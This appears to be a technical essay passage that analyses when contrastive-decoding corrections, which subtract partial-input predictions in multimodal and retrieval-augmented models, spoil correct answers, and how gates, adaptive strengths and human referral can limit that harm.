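The 60% in the first row is unusual because the model is less sure with both components than with either one, when two independent clues should make it more sure. If the labels are equally common, the image's odds of 3 to 1 and the text's odds of 4 to 1 combine to 12 to 1, which is the 92% in the second row. Moderate correction strengths don't overturn that answer. If α and β add up to 1 or less, the right answer can lose only when the full-input margin is smaller than at least one of the partial margins.

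The correction can fail when both partial predictions are right if the components interfere with each other, or if the model is overconfident about partial inputs because they are unlike its training data.

### The same condition for logits

For generated text, the usual rule is (1 + α) × full − α × partial. When the rule subtracts a single partial prediction, the right answer loses to a wrong one if its lead over that answer in the partial prediction is more than (1 + α)/α times its lead in the full prediction. This threshold is 3 at α = 0.5, 2 at α = 1 and about 1.33 at α = 3.

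A modest difference in probability can produce a ratio of 2, because the margins are differences between logits. Suppose a model assigns the right answer 99% probability from the question alone and 90% after it reads a document, with one rival taking the rest. The margins are 4.60 and 2.20. At α = 1, the corrected margin is 2 × 2.20 − 4.60 = −0.20, so the rival wins. The usual plausibility cut-off doesn't prevent this, because it removes only answers below a tenth of the leader's probability, which is 9% here, and the rival has 10%.

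Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this condition in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. When both predictions favour the right answer, the correction can reverse it only if the model was more confident without the document than with it. According to their proof, a reversal requires a very strong correction, but the example needs an α of only 0.92.

The subtraction does not depend on which answer is right, so with two possible answers it raises accuracy only if more than half of the answers it reverses were wrong.

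### Subtracting both components in full

In the extreme case, the simple formula subtracts both partial logits at full strength. As the earlier derivation showed, if the text and image are independent given the answer, this leaves only 1 / p(y), where p(y) is how common answer y is. The corrected prediction therefore doesn't depend on the post and is always the rarest answer.

For example, the sentiment training set that Wu and colleagues used has 8,954 positive posts, 3,461 neutral and 1,023 negative. If a model's predictions matched these shares, the double subtraction would give every post probabilities of 8% positive, 21% neutral and 71% negative. The model would then label every post negative and classify 8% of the test set correctly.

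Smaller strengths remove less evidence, so with α = β = 0.5, half of each component's evidence remains. The (1 + α) form also avoids the extreme case. Extended to two components, it multiplies the full-input logits by 1 + α + β before subtracting, and under the same assumption it counts each component's evidence more than once instead of removing it. Redundant evidence then makes the model overconfident, but the right answer still scores highest. A wrong answer can still overtake it if the model is much less confident with the full input than with the parts, as in the 99% and 90% example.

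### Measured losses when memory and document agree

Retrieved documents allow a direct test, since a document often repeats what a model already knows. Context-aware decoding subtracts the model's question-only prediction, which reflects its memory. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) made a test set in which memory and document agree. They had Llama-3-70B answer 500 questions from memory, then edited each document so that it gave the model's answer, right or wrong. They compared results on this set with results on an existing set whose documents contradict the usual answer.

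| Document and memory | No correction | Fixed correction, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 51.6% | 79.6% |
| Agree | 88.2% | 64.0% |

The correction gained 28 points on the conflicting set, where it was needed, but lost 24 on the agreeing set. General damage to the text could explain some of that loss, since a strong subtraction can disturb any token, but it can't explain all of it. The correction spoiled at least 27% of the right answers in the agreeing set. If it had spoiled answers at that rate in the conflicting set, it would have scored at most 73% there, and it scored higher.

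Wang and colleagues also measured how much the correction reordered the 20 most likely tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change, was 0.56 when memory and document conflicted and 0.57 when they agreed. Two predictions can favour the same answer and still differ in their confidence and in how they rank the other tokens, so agreement can leave a difference to subtract, although in theory it should leave none.

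A weaker correction did less harm but still lowered scores. On five ordinary question-answering sets, Llama-3-8B averaged 62.9% without correction and 43.3% with α = 1. When the team tuned α separately for each set, the best values it tried were 0.25 or 0.5, and the average was 59.2%. All five tuned scores were below the uncorrected ones, so an operator who tunes α should include 0 among the values.

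Jiang and colleagues report larger losses, but redundancy explains only part of them. They asked each model three versions of a question without a document, and counted the fact as known if all three answers were right and as unknown if all three were wrong. They then supplied a correct document. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the recorded one, before and after a fixed correction with α = 1:

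| Model | Memory right, document right | Memory wrong, document right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 64.8 → 21.3 | 59.5 → 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8 → 25.0 | 91.3 → 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 → 36.3 | 89.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 93.8 → 72.5 | 86.5 → 66.0 |

In the right-hand column, the subtraction should help, because it makes the wrong answer from memory less likely. Accuracy fell there too, so something else was going wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the correction also made models stop writing too late or too early. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B correctly answered Sudan but then copied a whole sentence from the document. Qwen2.5-7B stopped early and wrote "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". An exact-match score counts both as wrong. Only Mistral-7B lost far more accuracy when its memory was right than when it was wrong (58 points against 21), so the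 left-hand column is a poor measure of the harm from redundancy alone.

### How Wu and colleagues sort the cases

Wu and colleagues recognise that some cases should not be corrected. They compare the probability of the right answer across the full-input prediction and each context-only prediction, ignoring differences of 0.1 or less. This comparison requires labelled data. They use the resulting categories to choose examples for retraining and to train a gate.

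| Category | Context-only probabilities of the right answer | Invented example (full, image, text) | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Both higher than the full one | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 | 1,840 |
| Correct for the image | Image lower, text higher | 0.60, 0.30, 0.80 | 154 |
| Correct for the text | Text lower, image higher | 0.60, 0.75, 0.30 | 270 |
| Correct for both | Both lower | 0.95, 0.75, 0.80 | 145 |
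| Left out | At least one within 0.1 of the full one | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 | not listed |

The first row exempts the birthday post, which the correction would have got wrong. But all three predictions are also right in the fourth row. Wu and colleagues interpret a lower context-only probability as a sign that the context harms the prediction, but it may only mean that one clue is weaker than two. Independent clues that point to the same answer normally produce this pattern, so examples with ordinary redundancy can end up in the category that calls for the most correction.

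With two labels and strengths that add up to 1 or less, this mistake can't reverse the answer, because the full-input margin is larger than both partial ones. With three labels it can. Here is an invented positive post, corrected with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2:

| | Positive (right) | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Image only | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Text only | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
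| Corrected score | 0.27 | 0.31 | −0.18 |

All three predictions rank "positive" first, and both partial predictions give it a probability more than 0.1 lower than the full prediction does, so the rules require correcting both. The corrected answer is "neutral" because the partial predictions split the remaining probability differently, giving "positive" a larger lead over "neutral" than it has with the full input.

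Using the same categories for retraining can also do harm. For a case in the fourth row, the model is trained on masked inputs with deliberately wrong labels, so it learns to answer wrongly from content that may be sound evidence.

The prediction for an empty input would be a better baseline. A component supports the right answer if it raises that answer's probability above what the model gives with no input, even if the full input raises it further.

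The counts in the table need caution because the "no correction" category probably includes posts that the rules leave out. The counts add up to all 2,409 test posts, although the rules don't cover every case. The "no correction" rule also requires a full-input probability below 0.9 for the right answer. Three quarters of the posts are in this category, and it is hard to believe that so many meet that requirement when the fine-tuned model gets about 87% of all the posts right.

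Wu and colleagues report higher error rates in the three categories that need correction than in the one that doesn't. Correction helped more when the problem was the text than when it was the image. Where both seemed to need correcting, their system of specialised models was not the best method, and correcting for the text alone sometimes beat methods that correct for both. They suggest this may be because the subtraction is linear. Redundancy would have a similar effect, since correcting for one input leaves the other's support in place. The error rates are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

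### Whether masking solves the problem

A defender could reply that MID masks the meaningful content of the text or image before making the context-only predictions it subtracts. On this view, those predictions should contain only shortcuts, and removing a shortcut's support does no harm when real evidence supports the same answer.

This would be a good reply if the masking were accurate, but masking can leave real evidence behind, as in "nothing says [MASK] like [MASK]". One way to check is to show the masked inputs to people who have never seen the dataset. If they guess the labels better than chance, real evidence has probably survived.

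Even with accurate masking, the correction can subtract too much. A context-only prediction measures the context's influence when the model has nothing else to use, and that influence may be much smaller when the model also has the meaning. Suppose the right answer's full-input logit margin is 2.0, all of it from the meaning, and the context alone gives the same answer a margin of 2.5. Subtracting the context-only margin with the simple formula leaves −0.5, so the corrected prediction is wrong even though the context contributed nothing to the full prediction.

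Niu and colleagues address part of the problem by distinguishing good language context from bad language bias. But whether an association is good or bad can depend on the data. For example, "yes" is the usual answer to some types of question, which is useful to know wherever it remains true.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much removing such information hurts performance in *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect*. They trained a visual question answering model with two sources of shortcuts: a question-only branch like the one in CF-VQA, and a table of how common each answer is for each type of question, such as "how many". After training, they could either just discard a source or also subtract its effect at inference.

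| Shortcut source | VQA-CP, all questions | VQA-CP, number questions | VQA v2, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 11.9% | 63.5% |
| Question, subtracted | 53.6% | 13.0% | 63.5% |
| Question type, discarded after training | 56.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Question type, subtracted | 58.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Both, subtracted | 59.1% | 45.7% | 61.0% |

When the partial input was the question type alone, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on VQA v2, where the answers common in training are also common in the test. On yes-or-no questions it fell from 81.2% to 51.5%, which is close to chance. Most of this loss came from training, because discarding the table afterwards gave nearly the same result as subtracting its effect. Song and colleagues attribute the original model's higher score on VQA v2 to memorised bias. That is probably true, but the memorised frequencies were correct on this test,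 and a model that ignored them gave worse answers.

### Components that repeat each other and components that interact

Correcting for both components makes most sense when neither should settle the answer alone. For the post that pairs a happy text about spring with a picture of a bleak winter, the text alone might give "sarcastic" 30%, the image alone 50%, and the two together 60%. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the corrected scores are 0.34 for "sarcastic" and 0.06 for "non-sarcastic". The subtraction increases the right answer's lead because neither component supported that answer alone.

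In other tasks, the components mostly carry the same information. A product photograph and its description usually show the same product, and a cheerful caption usually accompanies a cheerful picture. Subtracting both partial predictions then removes valid evidence for the correct answer.

The name of a task doesn't reliably indicate whether its cases are redundant, though. "Nothing says equality like discrimination" is sarcastic without any picture, so a sarcasm dataset contains redundant cases too. The correction's effect on accuracy depends on how many there are and how often it spoils them. Suppose 80% of the cases are redundant, and the model gets 90% of these right but only 40% of the rest. If the correction spoils 3% of the right answers in the redundant cases, overall accuracy falls by about 2.2 points. To make up for this, it must fix 18% of the errors in the other cases.

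The published results do not show a net loss on tasks with more redundancy. Sentiment should involve more redundancy than sarcasm, yet MID raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 1.7 points on sentiment and 0.9 on sarcasm. The tuned correction strengths may have been low enough to leave most redundant cases unchanged, or the gains may have come from a better balance between the labels. To find out, an operator can count how many validation cases the correction reverses when all three predictions are right. Overall accuracy can rise despite these losses if the gains elsewhere are larger.

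### Errors that the partial predictions do not show

The correction also fails in the opposite case, when the full-input prediction is wrong but the partial predictions don't favour the wrong answer. If a partial prediction favours neither answer, subtracting it lowers both scores equally, so the wrong answer stays ahead. Under the (1 + α) rule with α = 1, its lead doubles.

The number questions in Song and colleagues' table are an example. Subtracting the question-only effect raised accuracy on them by only about one point. The version that used the answer frequencies for each question type reached 51.1% accuracy. It corrected 12,746 number questions that the question-only version left wrong, while the question-only version corrected 748 that the frequency version missed. Much of the difference again came from training, but the errors could be corrected, and the question-only prediction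 did not capture them.

Correcting for shortcuts in one input also leaves shortcuts in the other. Vosoughi and colleagues report that CF-VQA sometimes names a prominent object in the picture when the question calls for a number or for "yes" or "no". A question-only prediction can't reveal this error because it doesn't use the picture.

Correcting for both components still misses a shortcut that depends on their combination. If training posts that both mentioned the weather and showed a mug were usually sarcastic, but those that did only one of these were not, neither partial prediction would favour "sarcastic". The full-input prediction would, and subtracting the partial predictions would not remove the error.

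The components sometimes share an error. For example, a model may have learned an outdated fact from an old article that it later retrieves as evidence. Jiang and colleagues exclude cases where memory and document are both wrong, which they consider beyond the scope of rules that combine the two predictions. If the two predictions are equally confident in the outdated answer, the (1 + α) rule returns the original margin for any α.

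## Deciding, case by case, whether to correct

The subtraction corrects some answers and makes others wrong, so an operator would want to apply it only where it helps. A gate is a rule or trained classifier that makes this choice for each case. Gates are hard to build because the same scores can occur both when the subtraction helps and when it hurts. As in the earlier example, suppose the question alone gives "yellow" 99% and the full input gives it 90%, with the rest going to "green". The usual rule for logits reverses the answer at α = 1, which fixes an error if the bananas are green and creates one if they are yellow. With two possible answers, deciding whether to accept a reversal means deciding whether the model's first answer was wrong.

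A gate therefore needs some other information, such as the content of the case or a record of how similar reversals turned out.

### A gate trained on true answers

Wu and colleagues trained a gate for MID, their method of subtracting context-only predictions. The gate is a CLIP-based classifier that receives the original text and image together with the masked versions of both. It chooses among four options: no correction, correction for the image, correction for the text, or correction for both. Its training labels are the case categories described in the previous section. The true answers are needed to compute these labels but not to use the trained gate.

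With two labels, the categories form pairs that swap when the right label changes. The birthday post had probabilities for "positive" of 60% with the full input, 75% with the image and 80% with the text. If "positive" is right, both partial predictions favour the right answer more than the full one does, so the category is "no correction". If "negative" is right, the right answer's probabilities are 40%, 25% and 20%, so the category is "correct for both". The image and text categories swap in the same way. Anyone who knew the three predictions and the correct category could therefore work out the right label, so a perfect gate would also be a perfect sarcasm detector.

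The gate also does not receive the main model's scores, although its training labels were calculated from them. Supplying the scores would narrow the four options to two, but choosing between them would still require deciding which label is right.

An imperfect gate can still help. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-VL with plain subtraction and with the gate added:

| Task | Model | No correction | MID | MID with gate |
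|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Not fine-tuned | 71.94% | 73.22% | 74.88% |
| Sarcasm | Fine-tuned | 86.74% | 87.68% | 88.09% |
| Sentiment | Not fine-tuned | 67.95% | 69.12% | 69.29% |
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 69.79% | 71.46% | 72.58% |

On sarcasm, the gate adds 1.66 points without fine-tuning, or about 40 of the 2,409 test posts. Part of this gain may arise because the gate was trained on labelled sarcasm posts and the main model, in this setting, was not. With fine-tuning, the gate adds 0.41 points, or about ten posts. MID's results varied between runs by about half a point, so this smaller gain could be due to chance. The gated version also has separate correction strengths for each option, four in all instead of two, so it can fit the validation data more closely.

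The full system replaces plain subtraction with three specialised models, and a gate selects which one to use. This system reached 88.42% accuracy on sarcasm. When Wu and colleagues replaced the trained gate with one that used the true answers to pick the category, accuracy rose to 92.40%. They conclude that the gate is the system's main bottleneck. But with two labels, the correct category reveals the answer, so some of the four-point gap comes from information that no gate would have in practice. The 92.40% is therefore an upper bound that better training should not be expected to reach.

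### Where the trained gate goes wrong

Wu and colleagues also compared the gate's choices with the correct categories for the test posts:

| Correct category | Gate chose none | Image | Text | Both | Share chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,734 | 29 | 72 | 5 | 94.2% |
| Image | 140 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.5% |
| Text | 230 | 3 | 36 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Both | 129 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7.6% |

The gate chose "none" for 2,233 of the 2,409 posts. It chose the right correction for only 57 of the 569 posts that needed one and left 499 of those posts uncorrected. It chose correctly for 74.3% of all posts, while always choosing "none" would have been correct for 76.4%.

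Wu and colleagues call this behaviour conservative, because the gate makes no correction when its confidence is low and rarely confuses one type of correction with another. They chose the final version of the gate using a measure that favours precision over recall. Yet 106 of the 176 posts it selected needed no correction, so its selections were not very precise either. Some of these mistakes are harmless, because an unnecessary subtraction matters only if it makes a right answer wrong.

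Another table in the paper gives different figures for the same model, such as 13.5% instead of 6.5% for the image category. The two tables may come from different runs. The gate for InternVL2.5 selected posts more readily. It found 43% of the posts that needed correction for the text, but only 30% of its selections for that category were right.

The main cause is probably that few posts in the training data need correction. Wu and colleagues put the share at around 10%, and their breakdown for InternVL2.5 gives about 13%. In the test results above, 24% of posts need correction. These figures cover different models and different parts of the dataset, so they need not conflict. But a gate trained on data where few posts need correction will correct too rarely when more of them do.

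The gate picks the most probable of its four options, so it needs stronger evidence to choose one that was rare in training. If 87% of the training posts need no correction and 4.2% need one for the image, the evidence in a post must favour "image" over "none" by more than 20 to 1 before the gate selects "image". With the shares in the test set, 12 to 1 would be enough.

Wu and colleagues did not give the rare categories extra weight in training, but they suggest doing so or adjusting the gate's thresholds. An operator could also train the gate only on cases where the correction changes the answer, and have it predict whether the new answer is better. The subtraction leaves most answers unchanged, so most of the four-way labels have no effect on accuracy.

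### Adjusting the strength by disagreement

Other methods need no labelled cases and rely on the predictions themselves. Wang and colleagues designed AdaCAD for questions with a retrieved document. At each token, it sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction with the document (p) and the prediction without it (q):

α = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over all tokens. The result is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when no token is possible under both. AdaCAD therefore corrects strongly when the document conflicts with the model's memory and hardly at all when they agree.

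It avoided most of the damage that the fixed correction did to answers on which document and memory agreed:

| Document and memory | No correction | Fixed correction, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 51.6% | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| Agree | 88.2% | 64.0% | 86.4% |
| Both sets | 69.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% |

The tradeoff was a much smaller gain where the two conflicted. The highest α that AdaCAD used in an answer averaged 0.45 for conflicting cases and 0.28 for agreeing ones, so it distinguished them, though not sharply. COIECD, a method that sorts cases into conflict or no conflict and treats each group differently, scored 67.2% on both sets together, lower than the score without correction.

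Whether AdaCAD is worth using depends on how often the document conflicts with the model's memory. Across six question-answering sets and four models, it beat uncorrected decoding by an average of 2.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the one set built entirely from conflicts. On the other five, its average change ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the model. The conflict set also treats the document's answer as correct. If a retrieved document is wrong and the model's memory is right, the disagreement is just as large, and AdaCAD pushes the model towards the document's error.

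NoLan-Plus, from Ren and colleagues, does the opposite. It compares predictions with and without the image, and corrects more strongly when they are *similar*:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is another measure of how far apart the two predictions are, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The correction strength ranges from 0.8 for very different predictions to 1.6 for nearly identical ones, so NoLan-Plus always applies some correction.

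Ren and colleagues based the rule on LLaVA-1.5's answers to questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the image averaged 0.11 for hallucinated answers and 0.28 for the rest. They infer that when the image hardly changes the prediction, the answer probably came from the language model's learned patterns. But the averages don't show how many of the answers with low divergence were wrong. In their theoretical argument, they go further and define a hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image. By that definition, a correct answer that the text already supports would count as a hallucination.

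They tested three models from 2023 on nine sets of such questions. A fixed strength of 1 raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points over ordinary sampling, and NoLan-Plus added another 0.4. The adjustment could add little more because, at the average values of γ, the strength differs only slightly between hallucinated answers (about 1.6) and the others (about 1.4). Stronger correction alone does not explain the extra gain, since raising the fixed strength from 1 to 2 slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy.

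The larger gain is again measured against sampling. On random questions about COCO photographs, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 87.1%, the same accuracy Yin and colleagues got with greedy decoding alone.

### Correcting only where the model is unsure

Tang and colleagues apply the subtraction only at tokens where the model has low confidence. They measure confidence as the negative of the average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This number is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. The method compares each token's confidence with that of recent tokens and corrects only the lowest-ranking ones. For the second prediction, the model is given its own reasoning with the tokens it was most confident about replaced by placeholders.

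The tests used mathematics contests and text-only models. Averaged over eight runs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME contest rose from 67.9% to 71.7%. The team had chosen the confidence thresholds on that contest, but the same thresholds also raised accuracy by 2.9 to 5.0 percentage points on three others. This is some evidence that correcting a few uncertain tokens can help with reasoning, but weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the second prediction does not isolate one part of the input. The main comparison is with ordinary sampling and another selective method. It does not include the same subtraction applied at every token, so it does not show how much selecting the tokens contributes.

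Zhang and colleagues describe a similar rule in M3ID, which subtracts a prediction made without the image. M3ID corrects only when the most likely token has a probability below 30%. When a question has two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so M3ID would leave nearly every yes-or-no answer uncorrected.

A gate can also fail by correcting every input. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) tested a policy that skips visual contrastive decoding when the estimated loss from skipping it is below a set limit. No estimate fell below the limit, so the policy applied the correction to every question. In the same experiment, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. Results for a gate should therefore include how often it applied the correction.

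### Asking which component the question needs

A question sometimes shows which component the answer should depend on. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this for models that receive video and sound. The method first prompts the model to identify whether the question needs audio, video or both. It then turns the model's scores for those three words into weights that set how strongly to correct for each component. In one example, a video shows a hammer and the question is whether it can be heard. The uncorrected model answered "yes", but it answered "no" when the correction was weighted towards the sound.

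On a benchmark of such conflicts, the weights raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3%. Weighting all the corrections equally reached 79.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing weights case by case. Using only the correction with the highest weight reached 78.7%. A gate that is often wrong does less damage if it adjusts the strength of each correction than if it picks only one.

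This approach suits questions about a sound or a colour, but it helps little with judging the sentiment of a post, where both the text and the picture are relevant and either may contain a shortcut.

### Two test cases

Two examples show how differently these rules behave. In the birthday post, "positive" is right and both partial predictions favour it. In the second example, a confident shortcut, the bananas are green, but the model gives "yellow" a probability of 99% from the question alone and 90% with the full input. The calculations use the (1 + α) rule for logits, extended to two components for the birthday post. The last row is a simplified version of confidence-based correction that uses α = 1 whenever the leading answer has a probability below 70%.

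| Rule | Birthday post: strengths and answer | Green bananas: strength and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | 1 and 1: "negative", wrong | 1: "green", right |
| AdaCAD | 0.02 and 0.03: "positive", right | 0.03: "yellow", wrong |
| NoLan-Plus | 1.6 and 1.6: "negative", wrong | 1.6: "green", right |
| Only when unsure | 1 and 1: "negative", wrong | 0: "yellow", wrong |

AdaCAD preserves redundant evidence, but it also preserves a shortcut that still determines the full prediction. NoLan-Plus removes both. The confidence rule fails in both cases because the model had low confidence in a right answer and high confidence in a wrong one. If the bananas were yellow and the scores stayed the same, every result in the last column would switch between right and wrong.

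The choice between AdaCAD and NoLan-Plus therefore depends on what agreement between the partial-input and full-input predictions usually means in a particular task. AdaCAD's assumption is safer when both sources tend to carry the same reliable information, as a retrieved document and a model's memory often do. NoLan-Plus makes more sense when the text should reveal nothing about the answer, as when a question asks whether a given object is in a photograph.

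### A procedure for an operator

Labelled cases from the system's real use can replace this bet with a measurement. The operator runs the correction on all of them at the tuned strength, and sorts the answers that it reverses by which partial predictions had favoured the original answer. With two labels and plain subtraction, at least one of them must have done so, because otherwise the subtraction would have increased that answer's lead. These invented results are for 2,000 cases:

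| Partial predictions that favoured the original answer | Answers reversed | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Only one | 70 | 45 | 25 |

Correcting every case would fix 60 answers and spoil 60. Correcting only when a single partial prediction favoured the original answer would add a net 20 correct answers, raising accuracy by one percentage point. In that group, 64% of the changed answers were improvements, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the advantage is probably real. The operator should confirm the advantage on new cases and compare this rule with simpler controls, such as shifting every prediction toward one label by a constant amount.

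The original answer should stand if the correction would not reverse it, which will be true in most cases, or if the reversal belongs to a group where the correction has usually made right answers wrong. When there are too few labelled cases to tell, the safer default is to make no correction if all the predictions agree.

An answer is worth correcting if it belongs to a group where clearly more than half of the past reversals were improvements. That record is valid only while new cases resemble the ones counted, so the operator should repeat the count when the data change.

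The system should **pass the case to a person** if the record for its group is close to even, or if an error would be serious. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*c* and a referral 0, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. This rule needs probabilities that match the model's real accuracy. Corrected scores usually do not, so the system should decide on referral separately from the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding abstained only 3 times in 21,816 answers about photographs of food when the prompt did not ask for abstention. Confident answers based on shortcuts will pass any such threshold, so people should also check a random sample of the confident answers.

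**Retraining the model** makes sense if a symmetric test or a swap test shows strong over-reliance but no group of reversals is reliably an improvement. The predictions then don't contain enough information to separate shortcuts from sound evidence, and a more elaborate gate that uses only those predictions can't add it. New training examples can add that information, as Elazar and colleagues' swapped pairs did for T5-large. Retraining can also make sense when a gate works. Wu and colleagues' retrained Qwen2-VL was about as accurate on sarcasm as gated subtraction, and it needs no masked inputs or gate when in use.
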